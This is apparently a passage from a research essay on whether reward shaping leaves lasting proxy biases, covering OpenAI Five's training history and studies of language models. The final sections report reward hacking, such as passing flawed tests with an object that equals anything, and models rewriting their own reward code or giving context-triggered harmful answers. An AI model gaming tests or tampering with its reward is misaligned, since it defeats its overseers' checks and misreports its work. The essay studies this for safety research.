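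Straka and colleagues saved all eight runs of their reward comparison at iteration 5,000 and later resumed them with the same rewards. If they had also resumed a copy of each shaped run without the shaping, they could have made a useful comparison between agents that were never shaped, always shaped and formerly shaped. The four additional runs, at 24 hours each, would have taken about 96 GPU-hours, on top of the 382 that the reward comparison used.

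This first test would take few resources, but it would be limited because the shaping was potential-based and rewarded land and army together. A better test for lasting bias toward a proxy would reward agents for holding something at every step and give different groups different bonuses.

| Group | Until iteration 2,500 | After iteration 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | Win/loss | Win/loss |
| Land | Win/loss plus a fading bonus for territory | Win/loss |
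| Army | Win/loss plus a fading bonus for army size | Win/loss |
| Permanent land | Win/loss plus a constant bonus for territory | The same |

The land and army groups had the same amount of shaping, so comparing them would show the effect of what the shaping rewarded. Comparing both with the unshaped group would show whether they share a bias. The permanent group is a check that the tests can detect a bias, because its agents should clearly favour territory.

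Everything else would have to match. The bases should move apart at fixed iterations, so that faster learners don't get harder boards sooner. The learning rate and entropy weight should stay constant long enough after shaping ends to give agents a fair chance to change. The researchers should also test the agent's latest parameters rather than a running average. Straka and colleagues play with a running average of the network's parameters, in which the parameters from before a given point still have 37% of the weight 1,000 iterations later. Soon after shaping ends, such an average would still include parameters from shaped training, even if the learner had already changed.

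The agents should then play from positions in which the old reward and the game's own reward favour different moves. In Generals.io, every cell a player owns produces an extra unit every 50 turns, so players have a reason to grab land just before then. Researchers could collect positions where a player can either do this or send its army at a weakly defended base, and play out both choices many times to see which wins more often. If proxy residue exists, the land group should take territory too often in positions where attacking is better, and the army group should not. A group that was simply weaker would make other kinds of mistakes as well.

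The next step would be to force the attack and see whether the agent wins more often. Leenders and colleagues show why such interventions are needed. Their agent met the criterion for its "offense" command in 79% of the cases that counted in training, so it seemed to follow the command. But when they started games from the same position with and without the command, the army advanced no further with it. Other commands had large effects. From one position, the agent won all eight games when it built light units and lost all eight when it built heavy ones. A shaped agent that often takes territory might likewise be doing what any agent would do in those positions.

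The researchers would repeat these tests about every thousand iterations. If the groups converge, the shaping only affected the speed of learning. If the gap stops shrinking, they could raise the learning rate and entropy weight in copies of all the runs. If the gap then closes, the cause was probably slow unlearning, and if it remains, different equilibria are more likely. The first version of the experiment could leave out the opponent pool to remove one possible cause of a lasting gap, and a second version could add it.

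The compute required depends mainly on the number of runs. For paired runs, the constant in the earlier sample-size formula is half as large, about 7.85, and σ is the spread of the differences within pairs. That spread was about 110 Elo points in the reward comparison at iteration 10,000. Detecting an average difference of 50 points, which corresponds to winning 57% of games, would take about 38 pairs. At 48 hours per run, that is roughly 3,650 GPU-hours for two groups, about as much as all the training in the 2026 study. Detecting a difference in how agents choose between territory and attack might take fewer runs, if agents with the same history make similar choices.

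If the annealed groups showed no preference for territory, their results would need to be compared with the permanent group's. If the permanent group's agents also chose correctly in the test positions, the positions were too easy to reveal the habit, and the annealed agents might still have it.

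## Traces of changed rewards in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the world champions at Dota 2, is the best-documented case of researchers changing the reward during one long self-play run. But they never annealed its main shaping reward, which stayed on from June 2018 to April 2019. Instead, they raised "team spirit", the share of each player's reward that its team pooled, to 1 during training.

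The run therefore can't show what annealed shaping leaves behind after long training on wins and losses alone. It is better evidence that an agent's history matters in general, because the researchers also kept changing the game rules, the network and the training settings. They carried the learned parameters into each new version using methods they called surgery, which they used more than twenty times. In an early example, OpenAI (2018) described an agent that tended to drop wards, a kind of item, in whatever direction it was walking. One part of the network chose both directions, so the researchers split it into two copies that started with the same parameters.

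### The shaping reward and team spirit

Each of the five players on a team controls one character, called a hero. Berner and colleagues list points for about twenty kinds of event, including these:

| Event | Points | Who earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | +2.25 to +4.5 | Every hero on the team |
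| Gaining 1,000 gold | +6 | The hero that gains it |
| Gaining 1,000 experience | +2 | The hero that gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |

All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of game time, so 1,000 gold was worth 6 points at the start and about 0.8 after 40 minutes. The researchers also subtracted the enemy team's average from each hero's reward, so one team's gain was the other's loss. They modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping but noted that the guarantees of that method don't apply. For example, a hero keeps its points for gold even if it later loses the gold, so the points don't cancel by the end of the game.

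Team spirit, τ, then determines how much of the reward teammates share:

final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Suppose a hero can either collect 200 gold alone or help a teammate collect 300. At the start of a game, 200 gold is worth 1.2 points and 300 gold is worth 1.8. The table shows how many points the hero itself receives.

| Team spirit | Collects 200 gold alone | Helps a teammate collect 300 |
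|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Helping is always better for the team, but it gives the hero a higher reward only when τ is above about 0.91. The researchers started τ at 0.3 and ended at 1.

Rearranging the formula shows that this was a form of annealing:

final reward = team average + (1 − τ) × (own reward − team average)

The last term is a bonus for earning more than one's teammates, and its weight fell from 0.7 to 0. If this bonus left a lasting bias, a hero would still collect the 200 gold alone when τ is 1. There is weak evidence against a large bias. As the agent improved, it began to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do, which means the other heroes had learned to leave some for them. But a smaller bias could have gone unnoticed, because there was no full-length run with τ = 1 throughout for comparison.

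Berner and colleagues started with a low team spirit (τ) because a beginner learns faster if its reward depends mostly on its own actions. They tested this in short, small-scale runs that differed only in τ. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and the version that beat the champions scores 254. A lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of games. Agents with τ = 0 learned fastest up to a rating of about 125, but by 150, τ = 0.5 was best. They expected τ = 1 to be best later on, but the runs ended too early to check. The test supports starting low, but it can't show whether doing so leaves a bias, because it compared fixed values of τ rather than different routes to the same final value.

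### The 128 leftover parameters

The clearest leftover of a reward change came from a brief experiment with team spirit (τ), in which the researchers drew τ at random from four values in each game. Each value had its own list of 128 learned numbers, which the network received as input. The experiment didn't seem to help, so they ended it. Their surgery methods couldn't easily remove parameters, so they kept the input and always supplied the same list.

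Later, while debugging a failed surgery, a team member found that setting these 128 numbers to zero made the agent stronger. It won about 55% of games against the unchanged version. Berner and colleagues don't give the number of games, but 55% over 400 games would be unlikely to be luck.

According to them, training hadn't made this improvement because it left the shaped reward about the same. With the win reward of 5 points and the enemy's average subtracted, winning 55% of games instead of 50% is worth half a point per hero. A hero loses as much by falling 83 gold further behind its opponents at the start of a game. So a change that wins more games but collects slightly less gold may not increase the total reward, in which case gradient updates would not favor it. If only winning had counted, the same change would have increased the reward. This is a drawback of leaving shaping on that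 annealing might have fixed.

The 128 numbers were also an internal trace of an abandoned experiment, though it is less clear that they were a trace of its reward. They remained trainable after the experiment ended, so their values may have come mostly from later training. The extra input might also have caused the problem even if team spirit had never varied. Adding the same input to a copy of the agent without changing its reward would have tested this.

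When the researchers changed the 128 numbers in other random directions, the agent always got worse. They don't know why zero was different. The input was constant, so the network could have produced exactly the same behaviour without it by adjusting other parameters, and zero should not have been special.

The researchers could detect such a small trace because they compared a network with an edited copy of itself, which removes the variation between seeds. On the TrueSkill scale, a 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of only about 1.2 points, while identical runs in the small-scale tests differed by about 2. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a 1.2-point difference between two groups of runs would take about 41 runs per group, which is infeasible for an agent of this size.

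### Divine Rapier

After OpenAI Five beat the champions, the researchers trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with all the final heroes, items and inputs. When Rerun began to use one item, the Divine Rapier, its reward and rating fell. The researchers repeated the run without the item, and the agent continued to improve. The original agent had received the item in November 2018 without this problem.

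A hero that dies drops its Rapier, and anyone can pick it up, including an enemy. Berner and colleagues suggest that this made rewards too variable for the new agent to learn how good its position was. The original agent had received the Rapier only after its team spirit had reached 1, and sharing reduces this variation. Suppose the item earns its holder 10 extra points and is equally likely to end up with any of the five teammates. The standard deviation of a hero's reward from this source is then

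4 × (1 − τ)

which is 2.8 points at τ = 0.3 and zero at τ = 1. Sharing doesn't help if an enemy takes the item, because then the whole team loses out.

This hypothesis is plausible, but the original agent differed in other ways when it first encountered the Rapier. It had trained for more than 185,000 iterations, so it had already learned to fight and probably to avoid dying with a valuable item. The researchers also phased in new features where they could, gradually raising the share of training games that included them from zero, while Rerun had every item from the beginning. Resuming the failing run with τ = 1 would have been a simple test of their explanation.

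Even if the explanation is right, the new agent had trouble because of the reward it was receiving at the time, so the finding isn't an example of a bias from removed shaping. It does show that the order of changes can matter, since the Rapier was harmless to an experienced agent with shared rewards but harmful to a less experienced one with more selfish rewards.

### Rerun against the original

Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, using about a fifth of the compute. It is tempting to conclude that the original was held back by its past, and Berner and colleagues do say that it levelled off at a lower skill than the agent trained from scratch. But the two runs differed in almost everything:

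| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | 770 | 150 |
| Game rules, heroes and items | Changed repeatedly | Fixed |
| Network | Grew from 43 to 158 million parameters | Final design throughout |
| Team spirit | 0.3 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Reward horizon | 60 to 840 seconds | 180 to 360 seconds |
| Average uses of each piece of data | 0.8 to 2.7 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Learning rate | Raised and lowered in experiments | Simple planned schedule |

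(The horizon expresses the discount factor as a span of game time.)

Several of these differences could have hurt the original regardless of its reward. In the small-scale tests, using each piece of data two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning. The researchers also recall frantically changing the learning rate in the days before an August 2018 tournament, which they now consider a mistake. Loss of plasticity may also have contributed, since Juliani and Ash (2024) found in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it is common when conditions change during training with methods like PPO.

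If a fully shared reward is best for a skilled team, as Berner and colleagues expected, then Rerun overtook the original while still training on the worse reward, so the difference in team spirit can't explain its advantage. But measuring a lasting bias requires runs that end with the same reward, and these did not. There was also only one full run of each kind.

The original agent also improved a great deal despite its training history. OpenAI reported that the version that beat the champions, which came after eight more months of changes to the same network, won 99.9% of games against the August 2018 version.

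Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, replayed a game against the champions and had successive versions of an agent trained from scratch estimate the chance of winning at each moment. With more training, its estimates approached those of the original agent. This is some evidence that different training histories can lead to a similar understanding of the game. However, two agents that judge positions well should agree about who is winning even if they would play differently, so we can infer little from this about whether the agents shared the same habits.

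### Lane penalties and group fights

The researchers once added a penalty specifically to stop the agents from grouping together in one lane, one of the three paths that connect the two bases. Teams usually spread their heroes across the lanes to collect resources, but at one stage the agents preferred to stay together and fight anyone who approached. This earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. Berner and colleagues describe this behavior as a local optimum, which suggests that the shaping reward was part of the problem, since an early fight earns reward immediately and a stronger economy earns it later.

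As a remedy, they randomly assigned each hero to some of the lanes and took away 0.15 points for every second it spent in the wrong one. At that rate, a hero lost more points for seven seconds in the wrong lane than for dying. The penalty ended at a randomly chosen time in each training game (OpenAI, 2018).

A later test found that agents trained with and without the penalty improved at about the same rate, so the penalty may have been unnecessary. But the test compared ratings, not where the heroes went, so it can't show whether the penalty changed how they moved. It also compared agents that still had the penalty with agents that never did. To look for a lasting bias, the researchers would have had to remove the penalty partway through training and check whether the heroes continued to spread out more.

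Group fighting also shows how hard it is to trace a habit to its source. Early in training, OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to gathering resources. The final agent was more flexible and avoided fights when it was behind, but it still relied heavily on group battles. Berner and colleagues say that it kept many characteristics it had learned early on. This could be a lasting bias, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

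One possible explanation is that the shaping reward, which was still in force, continued to favour such fights. Another is that they are a good way to win, since a coordinated attack by all five heroes is a standard advanced strategy. A third is an old rule of the game, under which each hero had its own indestructible courier, a unit that delivers items, until August 2018. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the couriers brought so many healing items that the heroes could attack constantly, which led the agent to develop its "high-pressure playstyle". If the style outlived that rule, this would be hysteresis caused by a change in the game, not in the reward.

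Rerun could help separate these explanations because it never trained with the extra couriers. If it fought in groups much less often than the original agent, the old rule would be a plausible cause of the habit. If it did so just as often, training history is probably not needed to explain the habit. The published results compare how often the two agents won but not how often they fought in groups.

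### Training on wins and losses alone

As in Generals.io, agents can learn Dota 2 without shaping. In a small-scale run, Berner and colleagues rewarded the agent only for the result of the game. To their surprise, the agent reached a TrueSkill of 155 and consistently beat a scripted program rated at about 100. It needed far more games than the agent trained with shaping to reach the same level.

They also had to change the horizon. The shaped agent in this comparison had a horizon of 180 seconds, so a reward t seconds away counts for about

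e^(−t/180)

of its full value. For a win 45 minutes away, this is about 0.0000003, which leaves nothing to learn from in the opening. The unshaped agent had a horizon of one hour, at which the same win keeps about 47% of its value. So the two agents differed in how far ahead they looked as well as in what they earned.

The unshaped agent seemed to play the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game, as one would expect if it learned first from the moments closest to the result. This might also reflect a real difference in what shaping and winning encourage, but the agent's rating of 155 is still far below the final 254, so its weak opening could be unfinished learning. OpenAI reported a similar outcome from an earlier test in the one-against-one version of the game, where an agent trained only on wins and losses learned about ten times more slowly and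 reached a rating of 70 on the scale then in use, compared with 90 for the best shaped agent.

The one-against-one agent learned a useful trick, blocking the path of its own side's minor units, with the help of a special reward. A two-against-two agent that a team member left training over a holiday learned the same trick without that reward. Its other shaping rewards were probably still active, so this wasn't a test of unshaped play. Still, as with standing in sumo, keeping the trick after its special reward ends wouldn't by itself be a sign of bias.

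Neither unshaped run tests annealing, because both were compared with runs that kept shaping throughout. However, the researchers did take a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and resume its training with horizons of up to 12 minutes, alongside a copy that stayed at 180 seconds. The longer horizons increased its win rate against the version it started from, so a skilled agent could still adjust when its objective changed. Resuming training with rewards for only wins and losses, the test suggested earlier for Generals.io, would have shown how far the agent could also adjust habits formed under shaping.

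## What the evidence implies for hidden proxy goals in trained systems

Shaping trains a system on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Proxies are also common outside games. For example, developers may reward a language model for writing programs that pass a set of tests, then switch to better tests when they notice that it can pass the first set without solving the problem. The worry is that the model will keep pursuing the old proxy where nobody checks. The relevance of the experiments with game players depends on what "keep pursuing" means.

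### A habit, a representation or a goal

Suppose a wrestler still walks back to the centre of the ring long after the centre reward has ended. This may be a habit that survives because correcting it earns little. Perhaps the wrestler returns to the centre only from one rare position, where attacking would win, and has hardly ever tried anything else there. To test this, one could start many bouts from that position, keep training on wins and losses, and watch how quickly the behaviour becomes less common. If the habit survived because the position was rare, frequent practice should remove it. If the wrestler keeps returning to the centre and losing, something else must be sustaining the behaviour.

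The network might also keep a representation that no longer affects behaviour. For example, it might still encode the distance to the centre in great detail, even though the wrestler now fights just like one that never had the centre reward. Researchers look for such traces with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the distance from the network's internal activity. Every wrestler needs some information about where the rim is, so the probe is evidence of a leftover only if it finds more in shaped wrestlers than in unshaped ones. Researchers can then delete the representation and see whether play changes, or bring back the old reward and see whether the old behaviour returns unusually fast. Deletion is worth trying even if play looks normal, since OpenAI Five got slightly stronger when a team member set its 128 leftover parameters to zero.

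The strongest claim is that the wrestler still has the centre as a *goal* and will give up some chance of winning to get there. If so, it should find new ways to reach the centre, such as walking around an obstacle that blocks its usual path. It should also retreat to the centre when that lowers its chance of winning by 1 percentage point, but perhaps not when it lowers it by 50. The test positions need to be unfamiliar, because training corrects habits faster when they do more to reduce the chance of winning, so in familiar positions a wrestler acting from habit can show the same pattern.

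Both the goal and a costly habit of doing what the old reward paid for would count as proxy residue.

A language model might also pursue the old proxy because it believes the grader still rewards it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that can help check for this. The researchers train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) and the developer prefers ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The researchers then measure how much more often the first copy writes list comprehensions than the second.

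If the two copies write list comprehensions 90% and 10% of the time, the model is following the grader and should drop an old proxy once it learns that the reward has changed. If the figures are 90% and 85%, the model writes them whatever the grader rewards, which would fit a habit or a goal left over from an earlier reward.

Højmark and colleagues found a gap of 33 points in an ordinary open model and 86 points in a version that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards. The gap also tended to grow during the training of an OpenAI model. These results support the test, but they don't show that a removed proxy survives as a goal, because none of the experiments withdrew a reward and looked for what remained.

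### A habit that costs one win in a thousand

A good average score can hide a habit of this kind. Suppose one bout in 1,000 reaches a position where attacking always wins and retreating always loses. A wrestler that would otherwise win 50% of its bouts wins 49.9% if it always retreats there, a difference of about 0.7 Elo points. The sample-size formula given earlier, with a spread of 0.5 for a single bout, gives about 3.9 million bouts per wrestler to detect this difference, even with no variation between seeds.

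The training signal is just as weak. If these positions come up in one bout in 1,000 and the wrestler still attacks in 1% of them, it does so once in 100,000 bouts. In the earlier two-action example, a learner that chose the better action 1% of the time needed 108 units of training time to choose it half the time. If that choice came up as rarely as these positions do, the average gradient would be a thousand times smaller and the same change would take 108,000 units.

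This treats the position in isolation. In a neural network, the same parameters control play in many positions, so what the wrestler learns elsewhere might correct the retreat without extra training. It might also strengthen the retreat, if going back to the centre is the right choice in some common positions.

Someone who knows where to look can find the habit easily by starting the wrestler from the critical position, where it loses every time. An opponent in self-play can also expose the habit. If the opponent learns to force that position in half of all bouts, the wrestler loses those bouts, and the time needed to correct the habit falls to about 216 units.

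Language models can also look fine on average but misbehave in particular situations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on examples of insecure code, which is known to make models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained the same models on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The models could now pass the standard tests, but they still gave harmful answers when a prompt resembled the code examples, such as one asking for the answer as a Python string.

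In a related experiment, the researchers mixed the two kinds of data instead of using them in sequence. One model trained on a mix with 20% insecure code gave harmful answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary prompts but 22.3% of prompts with the coding format. If one test prompt in 1,000 had that format, those prompts would add about 0.02 percentage points to the average rate of harmful answers.

These models learned from examples, so the experiments illustrate how a leftover bias can go unnoticed but don't show what remains after a reward is withdrawn. Dubiński and colleagues cite a closer case, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found similar context-dependent misbehaviour in a model that had learned to exploit its rewards and was then trained further on human feedback.

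### Language models after the reward changes

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) reports an early experiment on correcting a gameable reward. The researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery. In a small share of trials, the models then rewrote their own reward code in a task they had not trained on. When the researchers retrained a model to stop gaming the early tasks, it tampered with its reward less often but did not stop completely. Because the retraining covered only the early tasks, the remaining tampering could be a habit in a situation that was never corrected.

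Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ran a more direct test in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained an open 14-billion-parameter language model on programming problems and rewarded it for the share of tests it passed, but the tests were incomplete and had three loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, so it would match every right answer. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on these flawed tests and at most 10% on a complete set.

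By about step 180, 40% of the model's programs were hacks. The researchers then made several copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward, without telling the model about the change.

They also measured the model's knowledge of the loopholes by showing it a fixed set of hacks and asking whether each program solved the problem, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and why. The knowledge score in the table is the share of hacks for which the model gave strong answers to all three questions.

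| Reward after step 180 | Hack rate | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tests, as before | Rose from 40% to about 65% | Rose from 0.74 to 0.78 |
| Complete tests | Fell from 40% to 3% | Fell from 0.74 to 0.71 |
| Random numbers | Fell from 40% to 4–7% | Fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 |

With the complete tests, most of the fall in hacking took 20 steps. After 80 steps, the researchers brought back the flawed tests, and the hack rate reached 25% within 22 steps. The original model had needed 164 steps to reach that rate.

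The hacking was evidently easy to correct while it was common and reduced the model's reward. The knowledge largely remained, which supports the claim about representations. It doesn't show that passing the flawed tests was still one of the model's goals, because a model can explain a loophole without having the goal of using it. A model trained to review other people's code for cheating should also score well on these questions. The complete tests also put no pressure on the model to forget what it knew, since they penalised only hacking.

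Beigi and colleagues see the fast return of hacking as consistent with the retained knowledge. But the 3% of programs that were still hacks may be enough to explain the fast return. In the two-action example, an action takes about 34 units of training time to go from 3% to 25%, and about 255 units if it starts at 0.4%. The ratio is 7.4, almost the same as the ratio of 164 to 22 in the experiment. If the original model hacked about 0.4% of the time, ordinary reinforcement could explain the whole difference without hidden knowledge. A better comparison would use a model trained on the complete tests from the start, with the same hack rate when the flawed tests are introduced.

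The researchers also deleted the directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the three kinds of knowledge. This lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary programming hardly changed (from 0.61 to 0.59), so these directions seem to contribute to hacking. However, the effect wasn't limited to hacking. The deletion also reduced honest solutions that passed the flawed tests but only part of the complete set, and it increased ordinary failures. One could test whether the retained knowledge speeds up a relapse by deleting it after the training on complete tests and then bringing back the flawed ones.

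Eighty steps is also short compared with the 180 steps on the flawed tests. The knowledge score had barely moved by then, but it might still decline over thousands of steps. A representation that has no effect now could matter later. The matched language models in *Similar Models Learn Differently* also responded differently to reinforcement learning, although the cause was earlier training text rather than a reward.

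### How these experiments differ from self-play

The programming model had no opponent. A fixed set of tests doesn't change in response to a model's weaknesses, so a rare habit can stay rare and lose little reward, whereas an opponent in self-play may learn to exploit it. But self-play can also preserve a habit, as it does when the opponent pool contains old copies of the policy or when partners share a convention. The programming model had neither old copies nor partners, which may be one reason its behaviour changed so quickly.

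Training also started from a pretrained model that could already write honest programs. When hacking was no longer rewarded, the share of programs that passed both sets of tests recovered towards 49%. But a wrestler that learned to stand in the centre before it learned to attack has no earlier skill to return to. Pretraining also makes internal traces harder to interpret, because the model had some knowledge of loopholes before it encountered the flawed tests. The honest baseline for the knowledge score was about 0.15, so only the excess over that baseline could be due to the proxy reward.

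The programming experiment changed the reward abruptly, when 40% of the model's programs were hacks, so there were many hacks to correct from the start. Annealing shifts the balance between the two rewards gradually, and the agent may lose the habits that reduce its reward most before shaping ends. The remaining habits could be mostly rare or have little effect on reward, and therefore be slow to disappear. The fast correction in the programming experiment may not carry over to them.

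Language models do have something that resembles an opponent pool. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and other creatures to a reward that was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality but favoured answers with creature words. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and the habit also spread to responses that didn't use it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never launched with it, mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than the previous model.

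This looks like a habit that persisted after its reward ended, but later training may have kept teaching it. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its training data contained many examples with goblins. Reused answers from an earlier model can evidently pass on a rewarded habit, much as old opponents can in self-play.

### Two positions on early rewards

According to one view, early rewards form dispositions that later training builds on. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by strengthening whatever led to it. On this view, a centre reward makes the wrestler more inclined to seek the centre rather than teaching it to want reward, and every later reward acts on a wrestler that already has this inclination.

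Shard theory researchers such as Quintin Pope ask whether advanced AI will have a mixture of desires that different situations activate, instead of a single goal that it pursues everywhere (AXRP, 2023). If so, an old proxy would probably survive in some situations and not in others.

Steve Byrnes, commenting on Turner's essay, adds that early goals could also persist because an agent that understands its own training may avoid experiences that would change its goals. This could matter for very capable systems, but nothing suggests that a simulated wrestler can do it.

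The opposing view is that enough optimization on the final reward removes any behavior that lowers it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defends a similar view in reply to Turner. He argues that if a system understands the world well, policies that choose actions because they lead to reward tend to outperform policies that just try to complete the task. He therefore usually expects gradient descent to select the reward-seeking policies over time. This suggests that after annealing, a wrestler that retreats when it should attack will eventually lose the habit.

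Turner and Christiano debated whether agents come to pursue reward itself, not annealed shaping. Christiano also agrees that policies trained by reinforcement learning are probably not pure optimizers of anything, so the claim that training removes every habit that lowers reward goes further than his own.

The essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes the same disagreement in terms of path dependence, which is how sensitive a trained model is to the details of its training, and doesn't take a side. If path dependence is high, features learned early shape what the model learns later, but if it is low, later training can overwrite them, sometimes suddenly. In one of the essay's scenarios, an early difference looks stable for most of training until a new component replaces the old ones. A bias that persists for 5,000 iterations could therefore disappear by 50,000.

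The best support for Christiano's side comes from cases where the behaviour lowered the learner's reward and was easy for the learner to correct. The programming model nearly stopped hacking within 80 steps, and the sumo wrestlers trained with annealed shaping rewards learned to attack. In the small single-agent problem that Pham and colleagues tested, annealing a misleading bonus removed almost all of its harm.

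Huang's strategy-game agents give Turner's side some support. They kept harvesting first after long guidance from a shaped helper, although it is unclear how long they trained afterwards. Evidence also suggests that earlier training changes how language models respond to later rewards. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) rewarded two models for exploiting flawed programming tests. One had learned assigned rules of character, and the other had learned rules grounded in values. Both had rarely hacked before, but on one benchmark the model with assigned rules then hacked 52% of the time and the model with values-based rules 13%.

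*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports a similar effect. A model rewarded for beneficial traits was more resistant to later training on bad medical advice, and its scores on three broader alignment tests fell by only 0.07 to 0.16. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so any reinforcement learning might have produced this resistance. In both studies, the later training worked against what the models had learned earlier, but neither study tested a temporary proxy reward.

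Some of the evidence from games is compatible with both positions. For example, the stag hunters who settled on hare can't correct this alone, however long they train. The positions differ more clearly about a habit that lowers an agent's reward and that the agent could correct by itself. If such a habit came up often and still survived long training on the final reward, that would be strong evidence against Christiano's position. If further training also removed differences that don't affect reward, early rewards would matter less than Turner's account suggests.
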